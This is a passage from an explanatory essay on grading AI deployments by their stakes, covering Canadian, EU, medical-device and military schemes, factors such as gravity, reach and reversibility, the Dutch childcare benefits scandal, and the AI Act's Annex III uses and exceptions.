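# Classifying AI Deployments by Their Stakes, and Deciding When Growth Calls for a New Review

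## What it means to classify an AI deployment by its stakes

Classifying an AI deployment by its stakes means grading a particular use of an AI system by how bad the consequences would be if the system failed or someone misused it. Governments, hospitals and companies do this because they run many uses of AI and have few people able to examine them. Grading lets them give more attention to a tool that helps decide who receives a disability pension than to one that books meeting rooms. The grade, or tier, determines how much testing, oversight and disclosure a use must have. For instance, under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal system at either of the two lowest levels needs no special approval to operate, while a Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head and a Level IV system needs approval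 from the Treasury Board.

If a dangerous use is graded too low, it goes live with the checks meant for a harmless one, and if a harmless use is graded too high, reviewing it takes time away from more serious cases.

### One model in three uses

A deployment is a particular use of an AI system, for a stated purpose, on real people or in a real setting. The grade therefore applies to the use, not the model. Suppose a regional health authority uses the same language model for three jobs. The first is drafting invitations to staff events, where a mistake means a wrong date and a second email to correct it. The second is summarising case files for an officer who decides sickness benefit claims. If a summary omits a specialist's letter, the officer may refuse a valid claim and leave someone without income. The third is advising doctors on drug doses, where a misplaced decimal point can kill a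 patient.

Official schemes also separate these uses, though not always in the same way. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes drafting documents that do not affect anyone's rights or interests, but includes summarising client information that officers use to determine eligibility. The European Commission is more lenient about summaries in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which interpret the list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act. A system that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits falls within a listed use, but the Commission would exempt it if it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

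The exemption depends heavily on that condition. An officer who reads only the summary cannot see what it left out, so anyone classifying such a tool under the European approach needs to know whether officers read the full reports and whether their caseload leaves them time to do so.

For the dosing tool there is an older medical scheme. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, set it out in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) as a common vocabulary, without the force of regulation. The category depends on two things: how serious the patient's situation is, and how much the software's output matters to the healthcare decision. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, reproduces the resulting grid:

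| What the software's output does | Patient in a critical condition | Patient in a serious condition | Patient in a non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Level IV has the highest impact. Software that supports the safe use of a medicine counts as driving clinical management, so dosing advice would reach Level III for a patient in a critical condition and Level I for a patient with a non-serious one. The description "advises on drug doses" is therefore too coarse to grade. The regulators also did not use the software's technical characteristics or the transparency of its inputs to set the category. They left these for the manufacturer to manage once the category is known.

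### Stakes, probability and risk

Safety engineers separate how harmful a failure would be from how likely it is. A better model, for example, would make fewer dosing errors, but an overdose would be just as harmful. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines severity as the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences, probability as the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and risk as a combination of the two. The highest of its four severity categories, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest, "negligible", covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000.

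The stakes of an AI deployment are close to severity, meaning how bad the consequences of failure or misuse would be, regardless of how likely they are. The term is broader than the military one because it includes harms such as a wrongly refused benefit or an act of discrimination. Stakes depend mostly on gravity, reach and reversibility. Gravity is how serious the harm is to one affected person, reach is how many people the deployment affects, and reversibility is how far, how fast and at whose cost someone can undo the harm.

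The simplest way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability of failure × harm if it fails

Under this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1,000-unit harm carries the same risk as a certain one-unit harm. Few people would supervise the two in the same way, but a single risk figure doesn't distinguish them, which is one reason to record stakes separately.

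A second reason is that the probability is often guesswork. MIL-STD-882E, as quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, states that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they estimate that of hardware. The standard therefore combines the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has over the hardware to set how rigorous the checks must be.

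Many schemes also grade stakes before they count safeguards, partly because the grade determines which safeguards a use must have. If planned safeguards could lower the grade, a department might promise human review, receive a lower tier because of that promise, and then no longer be required to provide the review. Canada's rules prevent this. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that produces the Canadian grade, putting the required measures in place does not change a project's impact level. The European Commission likewise holds that human involvement alone cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, since human oversight is one of the duties for systems in that class.

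Safeguards can also lapse when staff leave or budgets shrink. Recording what the stakes would be without safeguards shows later reviewers how much depends on them. For the same reason, the military standard keeps the first assessment of each hazard as a fixed baseline and records the programme's target risk level separately. It also prohibits listing a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment.

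One fair objection is that a grade that ignores safeguards makes a carefully built system look as dangerous as a careless one. Canada's questionnaire partly addresses this with a limited deduction for projects that score well on mitigation. Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body appointed by the federal government, included likelihood in its grade from the start and listed reversibility among the things that affect likelihood. That placement is odd, since being able to undo a harm does not make it less likely to happen. It is cleaner to record the stakes separately from the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and to use the stakes to decide how closely to examine the safeguards.

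### Intended purpose

To grade a use by its stakes, we first have to state what the use is. In the AI Act, this is the intended purpose, "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", together with its context and conditions. The provider is the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name; the deployer is the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the evidence for the purpose is in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but a full account of the stakes has to cover it too.

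This definition is hard to apply to general-purpose products, because their makers sell them for almost any use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a user could apply them to a high-risk task. The Commission's non-binding draft answer depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider's materials describe a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

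The provider's statement is rarely enough for the deployer. A hospital that uses a general writing assistant for prescriptions has created a use that the provider may never have considered. Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may also take on the provider's legal duties. The deployer's own statement should specify who will read the output, whom it concerns, which decision it feeds and under what conditions. For example, "Summarising medical reports for officers who decide new sickness-benefit claims" is specific enough to grade, but "Improving efficiency in claims handling" is too vague.

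### The system's role in a decision

That second statement says something about the system's part in the decision, which matters as much as the subject of the decision. The Canadian guide covers systems that contribute at any point in an administrative decision, including those where an officer has the last word. Its examples fall into four roles:

- Informs: the system gives the officer facts or a summary, without an opinion on the case.
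- Recommends: the system scores or assesses the case, or proposes an outcome, and a person decides.
- Decides an intermediate step: the system settles a question on the way, such as which applicants reach the interview stage, and a person makes the final decision.
- Decides alone: the output takes effect without a human decision in the individual case.

A system's real role in a decision can differ from its formal one, so ranking systems by formal role may not rank them by influence. The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three kinds of decision. People make "algorithm-based" decisions with the help of calculated information. In "algorithm-driven" decisions, a person still decides, but the system's output shapes the decision so strongly that it restricts the person's actual freedom to decide. "Algorithm-determined" decisions take effect automatically. An officer who has two minutes for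 each file and must justify every departure from the recommended outcome is probably making algorithm-driven decisions, even if the officer formally has the final say.

The European examples rely on the same distinction. The European Commission considers a tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines to be preparatory, because it does not evaluate the case at hand. A chatbot that answers the officer's legal questions about one applicant's entitlement is high-risk, even though the officer remains responsible for the decision. A system that only flags applications for possible fraud and leaves the investigation to a person is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Whoever classifies a deployment therefore has to trace how the system's output affects the case, since who signs the decision is weak evidence of the system's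 role.

### Scale of the use and scale of the model

"Large-scale AI" can refer to the scale of a model or the scale of its use. A model's scale is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The scale of a use depends on how many people and decisions it affects and how many places it runs in.

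For grading deployments, "scale" means the scale of the use, which can be unrelated to the size of the model. A short formula that scores every benefit claim in a country is a tiny model with an enormous use, while one of the largest language models in the world might only draft invitations for an office of six. Canada's directive is consistent with this, since it covers simple rules and regression (a basic statistical technique) as well as AI, provided that they assist or replace an official's judgement. Training compute may be a sensible guide to what a model could do if misused, but it does not indicate how many claimants will go unpaid if a particular system fails.

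### From demonstration to review

Uses change in scale over time, so the vocabulary has to cover stages as well as grades. A demonstration shows what a system can do, and its outputs are not meant to decide anything for real people. A pilot is a small deployment, limited in size and time, whose outputs do affect some real people. The Government of Canada makes the same distinction. Its directive excludes systems running on sample data or in a test environment, but it covers a pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about some clients, however few. The health authority would be running a demonstration if it tried its summariser on invented files. If two officers used it on live claims for three months, that would be a pilot, because a claimant could lose money as a result.

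A review is a documented examination of a deployment's risks and safeguards that ends in a decision to proceed, change or stop. It covers only specified ranges of volumes, people, functions and settings, called the reviewed limits. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a new review when the deployment meets it. The authority might review the summariser for one office, one benefit and 500 claims a month, and set triggers at 1,000 claims a month and at the addition of a second benefit. Some laws impose a similar requirement after a "significant" or "substantial" modification, and each law defines its term differently.

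### Where the practice comes from

Grading by consequences is much older than AI. The US military issued the first MIL-STD-882 on 15 July 1969, according to the standards seller Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. That edition defined hazard levels but had no matrix for combining them with likelihood. The next revision added probability levels, according to a history of the standard published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Data protection law later took a similar approach. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

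Rules for automated decisions soon followed. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has four impact levels, took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply, according to its 2021 edition. On 23 October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels for Germany. Uses at the lowest level would need no special measures, those in the middle might need a licence or continuous supervision, and those at the top would face a complete or partial ban. The Data Ethics Commission also called for an EU regulation based on the same idea. The European Commission proposed one in April 2021, and it became the AI Act, which bans some uses, lists others as high-risk and leaves most with few duties or none. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Commission now says its two sets of high-risk rules will begin to apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August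 2028. For products such as medical devices and lifts, the Act builds on the grades that product-safety law had already set instead of creating new ones, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026).

### The order of the work

The organisation first describes the deployment's purpose, the people it affects and the system's role in the decision. It then grades the deployment while the design can still change, because the grade determines which safeguards the builders must include. Canadian departments complete their assessment at the start of the design phase and repeat it before launch to check that the answers still fit the system they built. The organisation then tests the system at small scale, first in demonstrations and then in a pilot, and expands it in steps, each within limits that a review has covered. When the deployment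 meets a trigger, the organisation checks whether the description is still accurate. By then, the health authority's summariser may be serving forty offices and suggesting outcomes as well as summarising files, in which case it needs a new description and a new grade.

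## The factors that raise or lower the stakes

To judge how bad a failure would be, assessors can start with a test the United Nations wrote for companies. Under the commentary to Principle 14 of its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a voluntary method known as HUDERIA, applies the same three variables to AI and adds probability.

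In both documents, "scale" means gravity and "scope" covers reach. Software engineers use "scale" for the number of users, so someone who reads "large scale" on an assessment form may record the wrong thing. HUDERIA's "scope" includes how long the impacts last and how vulnerable the affected people are, as well as how many there are. A form that uses "gravity" and "reach" avoids the confusion.

### Gravity, reach and reversibility

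The gravity of a deployment depends on the worst harm it could plausibly do to one person. For example, a supermarket might use AI to choose substitutes for groceries that are out of stock. Most bad substitutes would be a minor inconvenience, such as the wrong yoghurt, but one containing peanuts could kill a customer with a peanut allergy. The average outcome is therefore a poor guide to gravity. Assessors who follow HUDERIA look for people whose characteristics would make a harm more severe for them than for others.

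Reach covers how many people the deployment could affect over its lifetime, and what share of each group they make up. The count includes people who never use the system, such as a benefit claimant's children. HUDERIA calls the affected proportion of a group its "level of exposure". Suppose a fraud filter wrongly blocks 2,000 people in a country of ten million. That is one person in 5,000, but if all of them belong to a minority of 4,000, the filter has blocked half the group.

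An error is reversible if the person affected can get back to where they were before it. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide from the United Nations human rights office, treats financial compensation as relevant only to the extent that it can restore people to an equivalent situation. The same error can be reversible for one person and permanent for another. If an authority wrongly stops a monthly benefit of €900 and pays the arrears later, a claimant with savings may lose little, but the arrears will not restore the flat that another claimant lost in the meantime.

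### Autonomy, dependence, power and correction

Autonomy matters because it determines whether anyone can stop an error before it reaches a person. Whoever checks the system's outputs needs the time, information and authority to stop a wrong one. If a system proposes a new insulin pump setting and waits for a nurse's approval, the nurse can reject it. If the system changes the setting itself, she may learn of an error only when the patient becomes ill. Requiring her approval helps less if she has sixty patients and an alert every minute, because she has little time to check each proposal.

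The stakes are also higher when people depend on the outcome, meaning that they can't refuse the system or get what they need elsewhere without serious loss. A person claiming sickness benefit has no other office to apply to, whereas anyone can ignore a bad film recommendation. A formal right to opt out may be of little use in practice. If asking for a manual decision adds four months to the wait, people without savings can't afford to ask.

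An imbalance of power makes errors harder to challenge. This factor applies if the deployer could punish someone for objecting, or ignore the objection without facing consequences. An agency worker in a warehouse may notice that the scheduling system has miscounted her hours but keep quiet, because the manager who would hear the complaint also decides whether to renew her contract.

Access to correction is a separate factor from reversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. A bank can reopen a wrongly closed account in minutes, so the harm is reversible at first. But the account may stay closed for months if the customer receives only an automated notice and can't reach anyone with authority over it. Access to correction depends on whether the person would find out that something had gone wrong, and whether someone would then have both the duty and the ability to fix it.

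A system's autonomy and people's ability to get its errors corrected both overlap with safeguards, which assessors normally leave out when they grade stakes. One workable rule is to count protections that exist regardless of what the deployer does, such as a statutory right of appeal, and to exclude those the deployer promises to add, such as a new complaints desk. For autonomy, assessors can grade the system's actual role in the decision.

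### The criteria in the AI Act

Lawmakers use a longer list of factors. The European Commission can add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list if the use falls in an area already on the list and its risk is at least as great as that of the existing entries. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider the eleven criteria in *Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act:

| Point | What the Commission considers | What it mainly bears on |
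|---|---|---|
| (a) | The intended purpose | Description of the use |
| (b) | How widely people have used the system or are likely to use it | Reach |
| (c) | The nature and amount of data, especially sensitive data such as health records | Gravity |
| (d) | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it | Autonomy |
| (e) | Harm the use has already caused, or significant concerns about it | Likelihood |
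| (f) | The intensity of the harm, and its ability to affect multiple persons or fall disproportionately on one group | Gravity and reach |
| (g) | How far people depend on the outcome, and whether they can reasonably opt out | Dependence |
| (h) | Imbalance of power, or the vulnerable position of those affected | Power |
| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Reversibility |
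| (j) | The size and likelihood of the benefits | Whether the use is worthwhile |
| (k) | Redress and preventive measures in existing EU law | Access to correction and safeguards |

The number of people affected therefore matters much more when lawmakers decide whether to list a use than it does afterwards. Providers check their systems against the listed uses, and screening job applicants is the same listed use whether a tool screens fifty people a year or five million.

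The criteria also mix stakes with other things. Past harm is partly evidence of how likely harm is, and a large benefit does not make a failure less harmful to the person affected. Mixing them is reasonable for the Commission, which has to decide whether to regulate a whole class of uses. An organisation grading one deployment should record benefits separately, because otherwise a project's popularity may lower its grade.

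Under point (i), the Commission may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. For example, a provider could not argue that a discriminatory refusal is minor because a clerk can overturn it with one click. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended much of the Act in July 2026, left these criteria unchanged. According to the European Commission, the Act also provides for an annual review of the listed uses. The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

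### Danger to safety

Safety risks, conflict over values and harm to marginalised groups raise the stakes in different ways, and one deployment can involve all three. Physical injury is the easiest to recognise. The assessor identifies what the output controls and asks how people could be injured if the output is wrong or late.

The same product can contain both harmless and dangerous uses of AI. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a system that serves only convenience or performance optimisation is not a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that predicts demand for a lift to shorten waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but it would be one if it also decided when the doors close and a fault could crush a passenger's arm.

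When an AI system runs infrastructure, its failures also harm people who have no dealings with it. A fault in the software that runs a waterworks affects every household on the network, as well as the hospital that needs clean water for dialysis. The severity depends heavily on how long the outage lasts, since most homes can manage without water for an hour but few can for a week. An assessor should therefore ask which other services would stop, how long people could cope and whether staff still know how to run the plant by hand.

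Damage to mental health is harder to see because there is often no accident to investigate, and the same words can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. A school might deploy a homework chatbot and find that some pupils talk to it at night about self-harm. This use is foreseeable even though the school's description does not mention it, and the worst outcome is a death. High satisfaction scores from other pupils would not lower the gravity of that outcome. Since the harm may build up over months, a grade based only on reported incidents will probably be too low.

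### Contested values

When a system recommends the wrong dose, doctors can usually agree that it made an error. That agreement is missing when a system gives moral verdicts, as the research demonstration Delphi did, or when it decides which posts to remove from a forum. Two people may know all the facts about a post and still disagree over whether the system should have removed it.

Disagreement about what counts as abuse affects how much an accuracy figure is worth. Developers often measure systems that flag abusive content against the judgements of human raters. Suppose 60% of raters think a type of religious joke is acceptable and 40% think it is abusive. If the majority view is treated as correct, a system that always sides with the majority would score 100% while overruling the same minority every time. The score measures agreement with the raters the developer chose, so a different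 panel could give the same system a different score.

When people disagree on moral grounds about what a system should do, an assessor can grade the severity of harm without settling the disagreement, by estimating the harm if each side is right and using the worse result. For example, a content filter that removes too much takes away people's chance to speak, perhaps on the only forum where their community meets, while one that removes too little may lead others to leave because of abuse.

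Systems that influence political opinion need a different measure of stakes from medical tools. Judging a system by how seriously it could harm each individual works well for a medical tool, but would miss most of the harm from political influence, because the effect on each person may be tiny. A voting-advice chatbot that consistently describes one party more warmly might change few minds, but a few votes can decide an election, and elections are hard to rerun. For effects on democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe suggests giving particular weight to impacts that reach many people and last a long time.

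Raising the grade of every system that contains value judgements would put nearly everything in the top tier, because nearly every system contains them. A narrower rule would raise the grade only when a system imposes one answer on people who have not chosen it, or tries to persuade people without their knowledge. Under that rule, a chatbot that sets out the arguments about euthanasia at a user's request would keep a low grade, while a hospital tool that ranks patients for a transplant would get a higher one.

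### Marginalised groups

Errors often concentrate in one group, and an overall error rate can hide this. For example, a system that processes 100,000 benefit claims and gets 2,000 wrong has an error rate of 2%. If 1,000 of those errors fall on a minority of 5,000 claimants, the error rate is 20% for that minority and about 1% for everyone else.

The people harmed by these errors may also be the least able to challenge them. They may not read the official language well, have money for a lawyer or dare to contradict an authority that can affect their residence permit. So they complain less, and the organisation may take the small number of complaints as a sign that the system works.

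Missing data makes the problem worse in two ways. A model trained on few examples from a group tends to perform worse for that group, and an organisation that doesn't record who belongs to the group cannot measure how much worse. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports Amnesty International's view that "unrepresentative data" in Serbia's welfare system reinforces existing discrimination. The lack of records is partly a legal problem, because European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and where other data would not be enough.

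Removing ethnicity from the inputs does not stop a system from treating ethnic groups differently, since a postcode or a low income can stand in for ethnicity. An assessor therefore has to estimate before launch which groups the outputs will affect, using whatever evidence exists, including how the same office treated those groups in the past.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, such errors grew into a national scandal. The tax authorities had run the country's childcare benefit since its introduction in 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find applications that were likely to be inaccurate and might be fraudulent. The model gave each application a risk score, and its self-learning algorithm could change how it scored people without a programmer writing the changes.

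When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended the benefit and opened an investigation. They asked parents for more evidence of their entitlement, but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. The civil servants could not have explained the score, because they did not see which information had produced it. Management had also given the operation a bad incentive by requiring it to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its own costs, whether or not the accusations were correct.

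Small mistakes then had large consequences. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, could lead the authorities to label a family fraudsters and demand large sums back at once. Amnesty describes families who fell into debt, lost their jobs or homes, or broke up under the strain.

The model used nationality as an input. Amnesty reports that it had a field reading "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, which Amnesty concluded was racial profiling. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database differs slightly, naming dual nationality and low income as the major risk indicators. The difference matters for reconstructing the model, because someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would answer "yes" to the field Amnesty describes. In both accounts, the authorities treated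 nationality as a sign that an application might be wrong.

The affair became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet fell in 2021. Amnesty found that the tax authorities had not assessed the model's human rights risks before using it and had taken no steps to prevent discrimination. It also found that supervision was too fragmented to catch these failures.

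The official count of victims is still growing. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). For about 14,740 of the recognised parents, a quick first check did not establish harm but a fuller assessment later did. A redress scheme that relied on the quick check alone would have missed these parents, who make up roughly a third of all recognised victims.

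Recognised parents received an average of about €40,400. Government answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, put the total at more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. These sums are an unreliable measure of the harm, because about 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, the guaranteed minimum, whatever their actual loss. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (July 2026), the state secretary acknowledged that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament. Other parents believe they have received too little or that the government wrongly rejected them. By the end of 2025, the redress office had received 19,903 objections, and about 8,700 of them were still open.

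The algorithm was only partly responsible for this. Harsh recovery rules and officials' rigid reading of the law turned a missing signature into a ruinous debt, and Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model helped determine who would face those rules, and it disproportionately selected people without Dutch nationality. The ministry's total does not show how many of the 43,753 parents the model had selected.

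That division of labour makes the case useful for grading. The system's formal role was only to choose applications for officials to check, but an assessor who followed a selected application through the office would have found a suspended payment, an unexplained demand for evidence and a debt due immediately. The stakes came from the whole procedure around the score, and almost every factor raised them. The families depended on the money, could not opt out and had no effective way to correct a mistake.

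### One grave harm or many small ones

Nearly everyone would agree that ten wrongly refused pensions are worse than one. People disagree about how to aggregate harms of unequal severity. Some hold that grave harm to one person is enough to put a deployment in the top tier, while others hold that small harms to millions can add up to something worse.

The case for putting grave harm first is that no one person suffers the combined total of many small harms. Suppose a faulty calculator costs two million people €3 each, while a faulty eligibility check makes one disabled man homeless. The first error costs €6 million in total, but no one loses more than €3. Each of the two million could reasonably accept that loss so that the man could keep his home, but he could not reasonably accept homelessness to save them €3 each. Adding the harms together also requires someone to decide how many minor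 losses equal one person's homelessness, and the organisation that wants a lower grade is often the one that decides.

A scheme built on this view sets the tier by the worst plausible harm to any one person, however few people the system serves. But almost any system could lead to someone's death through a long enough chain of events, so even the supermarket's substitution tool would reach the top tier. To stay usable, the scheme needs a rule about how direct or plausible the path to harm must be, and the grade then depends partly on probability, which it was supposed to exclude.

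Defenders of aggregation can reply that societies routinely accept grave harms to a few people in exchange for small benefits to many. Lower speed limits would save lives, yet most people accept faster roads because they save millions of drivers a few minutes. A loss that is small on average is also rarely small for everyone. If an error leaves two million claimants €40 short, most will manage, but if one in a thousand misses a rent payment as a result, 2,000 households are in trouble. Some harms, such as a distorted election, also fall mainly on society as a whole rather than on any individual.

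On this view, a scheme needs thresholds for reach, so that a mild harm moves up a tier when it affects enough people. It also needs a minimum severity below which reach doesn't raise the tier, or enough misdated event invitations would rank with a death. These cutoffs are hard to justify. For example, there is no obvious reason to set a threshold at 100,000 people instead of 80,000.

Under the United Nations guide, an impact can count as severe because of its gravity, its reach or how hard it is to remedy, and any one of these is enough. HUDERIA similarly accounts for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but it lets each organisation decide how to combine the variables. In a tiered scheme, this means grading a deployment separately for gravity and reach, then keeping the higher grade. Averaging scores for the factors would be a mistake, because low reach could then offset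 a risk of death.

This either-or rule seems best for classification, because a grade determines how closely to examine a system and does not force anyone to choose between victims. The disabled man's case and the two million underpayments can both receive a full review. The dispute matters only when there are too few reviewers for both. Under Principle 24 of the United Nations principles, companies should then start with the most severe impacts, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The homeless man would come first, since the €3 payments can wait.

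### Whom to consult on the grade

Designers know how the system works, but they often know little about the lives it will affect. An official sees a missing signature as a gap in a form and a repayment demand as a routine letter, but a parent knows that the demand will arrive the same week the rent is due. Facts like this determine the gravity and reversibility of harm, and they do not appear in the technical documentation.

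Principle 18 of the UN principles therefore calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". Companies should consult people directly and allow for language and other barriers. Where direct consultation is impossible, they should turn to credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. HUDERIA gives priority to people who are disproportionately at risk, are especially vulnerable to the harm or have little influence over how the system works. It also has assessors consider how their own background, income and position might limit what they notice.

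For the sickness-benefit summariser, the health authority could speak to recent claimants, including some whose claims it wrongly refused, and to a disability organisation. It should also ask the officers who will read the summaries and the staff who handle appeals, since they know which errors are common and how long corrections take. Lawyers and data scientists can check what these people say against the law and the system's design. A single representative on a large committee is unlikely to be enough, particularly if the committee meets after the authority has signed the contract.

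Consultation takes time, and a tool that books meeting rooms does not justify convening a panel. But if the grade decides how much consultation to do, the organisation must assign the grade before hearing from the people who could correct it. HUDERIA addresses this by working in stages. Assessors make a first estimate from documents and research, use it to decide whom to involve, and then reassess the harms after hearing from those people. The Council of Europe approved supporting resources for the first stage in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). A first estimate made without affected people may be too low and end the process there, so in doubtful cases assessors should talk briefly with a few of them before making the estimate.

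HUDERIA presents no evidence on how often consultation changes a grade. In the Dutch case, according to Amnesty International, the authorities failed to act even though citizens, lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and the National Ombudsman had all raised the alarm about the childcare benefits system. Because hearing about a problem is not enough, an organisation that consults people should record what they said about the stakes, and whoever approves the grade should have to respond in writing to any claim that the grade is too low.

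## Classifying by a list of uses

Weighing gravity, reach and reversibility for every deployment is slow, and two careful assessors can still disagree. With a list, the rule-maker does most of that work in advance by naming the sensitive uses. An assessor then checks whether a deployment's use is on the list and whether an exception applies. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed scheme of this kind. The US government classifies its own systems with a shorter list, backed by a general test.

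### The order of questions in the AI Act

A provider can work through the Act in six steps:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines one? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? If so, nobody may sell or use the system for it.
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under EU product law? If so, Article 6(1) makes it high-risk.
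4. Is its intended purpose one of the uses in Annex III? If not, it is not high-risk. If so, Article 6(2) makes it high-risk unless an exception applies.
5. Does it meet one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3)? If not, it stays high-risk.
6. Does it profile people? If so, the provider cannot use the exception.

The definition in step 1 covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. If a manager types a rule into a spreadsheet to reject every applicant with less than three years' experience, the spreadsheet would normally be exempt, although someone can miss out on a job because of it, just as they can because of a trained model. Canada's directive covers both the spreadsheet and the trained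 model.

Article 5 now bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, counts the ninth as two bans, so totals differ between guides. A practice that Article 5 does not ban can still be high-risk. For instance, an employer may not use cameras to judge whether staff are bored, but a system that reads emotions for medical or safety reasons is normally high-risk, not banned.

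Step 3 concerns physical products and their software, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. It applies only if the AI is a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess that product. Safety components include parts whose failure could hurt someone, such as the lift-door control, and parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Where product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised European standards instead of an outside assessor, the manufacturer keeps that choice.

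The 2026 amendments treat machinery differently. A safety system in a factory robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the duties will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements by August 2028.

### The uses in Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk, and a small change of purpose can take a system off the list or into an exception. The European Commission draws these lines in its draft:

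| Area | High-risk use | Similar use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Comparing a traveller's face at the border with a criminal database | Comparing it with the photo stored in the traveller's own passport |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a school | Sorting applications by the school year the pupil applied for |
| Employment | Ranking candidates for a recruiter | Ranking vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool herself |
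| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |

The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, so classification depends on what the system is for, not how it has been used. A provider cannot avoid the tier by splitting a system into parts. Suppose one module extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results. Each might look procedural, but the Commission would assess them together as a system that ranks applicants. It applies the same approach to AI agents that pass work to one another.

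Under the Commission's draft, the intended purpose of a general-purpose product includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. DLA Piper calls this effectively a presumption and warns that it may set a high bar, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The rule closes an obvious loophole, but it makes the grade depend less on the actual use. Even if an office uses a general assistant only to write party invitations, the assistant's provider could still have to meet the high-risk requirements for it.

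### The exceptions and the profiling rule

A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A system may sort scanned visa documents into fixed folders, but it loses the exception if it labels some of them "less useful".
- **It improves the result of work a person has finished.** It may make a written decision clearer, but it may not propose a substantially different outcome.
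- **It detects patterns in past decisions.** It may flag that a teacher's marks are inconsistent, but it may not replace or influence those marks without proper human review.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** It may index and link the documents in a file, but it may not recommend an outcome.

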